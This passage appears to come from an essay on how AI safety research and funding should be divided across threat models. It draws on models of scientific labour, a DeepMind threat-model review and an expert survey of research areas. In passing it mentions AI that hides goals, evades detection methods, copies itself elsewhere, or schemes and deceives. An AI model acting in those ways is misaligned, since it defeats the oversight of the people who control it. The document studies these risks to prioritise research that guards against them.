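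Prizes also fail in another case Kitcher considered, when a problem needs several people before anyone makes progress. Suppose, using one of his curves, that five researchers on either danger are certain to prevent it if it comes, while one researcher alone has about a 10% chance. With all ten on A, the group's total is 0.5 and each person has a 5% chance of the prize. Anyone who moved to B alone would have a 3% chance, so nobody moves, although five and five would give a total of 0.8. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole team at once. A neglected danger may therefore need a single grant for five people, because five people offered separate grants could all refuse.

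Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, has studied how a field can abandon a good idea too early, using research on stomach ulcers as his example. In 1954 a respected specialist examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria and concluded that none could live there. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Most researchers then turned from bacteria to stomach acid. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that a bacterium was the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

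Zollman built a computer model of this kind of mistake. Simulated scientists choose between two treatments, one very slightly better than the other. Each uses whichever treatment currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of the scientists they are in contact with. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups did better when each scientist saw only two others' results, or when everyone saw all the results but started with strong opinions. When scientists had both strong opinions and little contact, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs temporary disagreement.

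Wu, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, found something similar in a model of scientists who copy one another. If they always copy the best solution they can see, the group may get stuck on a mediocre one. If they copy any solution better than their own, they explore more before settling on one, provided they don't copy too often.

These models face good objections. Philosophers who re-examined Zollman's found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is especially hard to learn about, and even then the group takes longer to reach the truth. Others doubt that history contains many cases in which too much communication hurt scientists' work. AI safety may well be hard enough to learn about, since researchers can't run repeated trials of a catastrophe. But anyone who expects dangerous AI within five years has no time for a delay like the one over ulcers.

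Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, object that the models of Kitcher and Strevens suit races towards a single answer, such as the structure of DNA. Most research isn't like that, because one group's discovery opens up questions for the next. They also think it unrealistic to assume that scientists know each project's chances in advance. In their simulation, scientists explore an unknown landscape of possible approaches. Followers, who are drawn to what others have already found, did worse than scientists who ignored everybody else. Mavericks, who avoid approaches already tried, did far better than either, and adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive.

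Their criticism applies to the example of the ten researchers, since nobody knows that A has a 50% chance and B 30%. Safety researchers' estimates of the various scenarios differ enormously. But disagreement can help divide researchers between the dangers, as the planner would. If six of the ten thought A more likely and the other four thought B more likely, and each worked on the danger that worried them most, they would arrive at the best split by accident.

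### Threat models in real decisions

*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviews ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The team judged each account by how much it would help them think of and choose between alignment projects. They warned readers not to treat the results as an overall verdict on each work.

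This test can favour different arguments from the tests of a strong argument. Kenton and colleagues praised Carlsmith's six premises for helping people to estimate probabilities and find out where they disagree. But they thought his report made it hard to come up with concrete research questions, because it doesn't explain how anyone would come to build such systems. Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many fields and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Kenton and colleagues found little explicit argument for it, but thought it might suggest useful projects, because it shows why a method has to keep working on much more capable systems.

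It is reasonable for a laboratory to choose projects by whether they suggest useful experiments. A poorly supported scenario can still suggest a cheap and informative experiment, while a well-supported one may give an engineer nothing to work on. The drawback is that teams will tend to pick the dangers that suit their existing skills and equipment. Kenton and colleagues liked one account partly because it described a specific kind of system that researchers could study with ordinary machine learning experiments. All ten accounts were about misaligned AI, which is an appropriate focus for an alignment team. But if every team chooses what is convenient for it, nobody may study the danger of a coup.

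In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which describes how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how that AI causes a catastrophe. The risk model helps researchers find solutions, but those solutions may not work on real systems if the development model is wrong. He thought the field did not yet have convincing examples of either.

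Many researchers may not start from a threat model. When someone asked Paul Christiano why so few people had written concrete accounts of an AI catastrophe, he guessed that any detailed story was almost certain to be wrong, and that most people had a specific theory of change (an account of how their work will do some good) that they found more exciting. This surprised the questioner, who had assumed that a threat model usually lay behind the theory of change. Christiano replied that most people did have expectations on particular points, such as how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences and how well humans will understand them.

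A researcher who develops better ways to read a model's internal workings may be able to say exactly how these methods would help, but only vaguely what disaster they would prevent. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a fire engineer can improve sprinklers without predicting which building will burn. But a funder who asks for a threat model will sometimes get one that the applicant invented for the application.

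Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute are running a project to make threat models explicit. The team excludes documents that propose solutions while taking the danger for granted, and asks experts to suggest works its search has missed. *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, published while the team was still reviewing the literature in spring 2026, says the team next wants to work towards consensus on the main assumptions and cruxes, and then to ask which kinds of alignment and which policies would help against each threat. According to the call, researchers often talk past each other because they have different threats in mind and don't say so.

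That complaint is fair, but consensus could do harm if it led everyone to work on the same danger. Kitcher's distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it offers a way to avoid this. All ten researchers could agree that A is more likely than B, and four could still work on B because the other six are already working on A. The project would be most useful if it got people to agree on what each threat model assumes and left them free to work on different ones.

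It would also have to decide how much agreement counts as consensus. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of the experts' ratings to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than half to match the median exactly. By that rule, a group could reach consensus even if 49% of its members chose a different rating from the majority. This seems sensible for rating how severe a risk is, but a weak basis for telling the 49% to change what they work on.

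### Asking experts what to fund

Experts can also rate research projects directly. O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. The 53 who did so rated each one from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise".

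| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what new abilities larger models will have | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
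| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The second statement is about what additional money would achieve, which is much closer to what a funder needs to know than which catastrophe is most likely. It also separates how important a problem is from how much progress the money would bring. The experts rated controlling access to models as highly important but doubted that $10 million would help much. Similarly, the most cost-effective priorities in Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* are shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or difficult technical research.

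The ranking is fragile. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have fallen to third place, and an answer of 3 would have put it sixth. Monitoring AI agents, in fourth place, is based on nine ratings, so it looks like a safer choice.

The survey is also subject to the influence of motives. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate the areas in which they had expertise, and people are often experts in a subject because they think it matters. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, but this is weaker evidence than if they had been rating other people's fields. The responses were anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own work. One respondent did raise a problem with the top-ranked area, worrying that better forecasts of what larger models can do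 might also help companies build them.

The definitions also limit what we can learn from the results about existential risk. The crash of a single airliner can kill more than 100 people, so an area could score highly by preventing accidents from which the world would quickly recover. The survey left out policy and governance, so its recommendations couldn't have included much of the work on human takeover that attendees of the 2026 summit wanted to expand. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

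### Four policies for choosing research

A funder could let researchers follow their own motives, or it could fund work on the danger with the strongest argument behind it, work that would help against several dangers, or work to improve the threat models. Each policy would be best in some circumstances.

| Policy | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow motives | Motives vary, nobody knows the odds and switching is costly | Everyone may have joined for the same reason |
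| Follow the strongest argument | The field is tiny, or one danger is far likelier than the rest | Extra people soon add very little |
| Fund work useful under several threat models | General methods are more than about half as effective as specialised ones | One flaw can defeat the work everywhere |
| Fund research on the threat models | It has a fair chance of settling something, and people would then move | It may change nobody's plans |

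Following motives does surprisingly well in the example of the ten researchers. If each of them tossed a coin to choose between A and B, the expected total would be 0.52, compared with 0.45 if everyone worked on the likelier danger. Following motives would do equally well if motives were as varied as coin tosses and each person was equally good at either problem. The policy fails if everyone chooses the same problem, which happens when one famous book or scenario brings them all into the field. A funder can check for this by counting how many people already work on each danger. Motives are therefore a good way to decide who should work on B, but not how many people should.

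**Following the strongest argument** gives the right answer for the first three researchers. For all ten to belong on A, A would have to be about seven and a half times as likely as B. None of the main arguments for AI risk is that much stronger than the others, and they rank differently on different tests of strength. Other things being equal, a well-supported danger should still get more people than a poorly supported one, as in the example, where A gets six and B gets four.

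**Work that helps under several threat models** avoids much of the guessing. A reliable way to find hidden goals in an AI could reveal that it was misaligned, or that its makers had secretly trained it to be loyal to them. Better security at AI companies could stop terrorists from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. If each researcher on a general method had a 12% chance of preventing whichever catastrophe is coming, ten of them would give a total of 0.8 × (1 − 0.88¹⁰), or 0.58, which is higher than the total for the best split of specialists. With a 10% chance each, the total would be 0.52, and the specialists would do better. So general work needs to be only a little more than half as effective as specialised work to be the better choice.

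These totals assume that the researchers fail independently. If all ten relied on the same method of detecting hidden goals, an AI clever enough to evade it would cause them all to fail. A funder also has to check that work to reduce one danger doesn't increase another. Training an AI to obey its owner perfectly would help against misalignment, but it would also help an owner who was planning a coup.

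Research on the threat models could be the most valuable of all if it succeeded. Suppose one of the ten researchers first tries to find out which danger is real while the other nine wait. If she succeeds, all nine work on that danger and the total is 0.69. If she fails, they split six and three and the total is 0.52. Her work is therefore worth doing if her chance of success is more than about 17%.

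That may be optimistic. In eight weeks, concerned and sceptical forecasters found some good cruxes, but even those would remove only about 5–9% of a person's uncertainty about AI risk. The other nine researchers would also have to be willing to change projects, and Mara's former colleague kept his project after he changed his mind.

Threat-model research can be useful without settling which danger is real. It might show that two dangers share a premise, that a method would work against only one of them, or that a danger is much smaller than people thought. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* invites careful arguments against the risks as well as arguments for them. Few people who joined the field to prevent a catastrophe will be eager to spend a year arguing that it won't happen, so funders who want that work will probably have to ask for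 it and pay for it.
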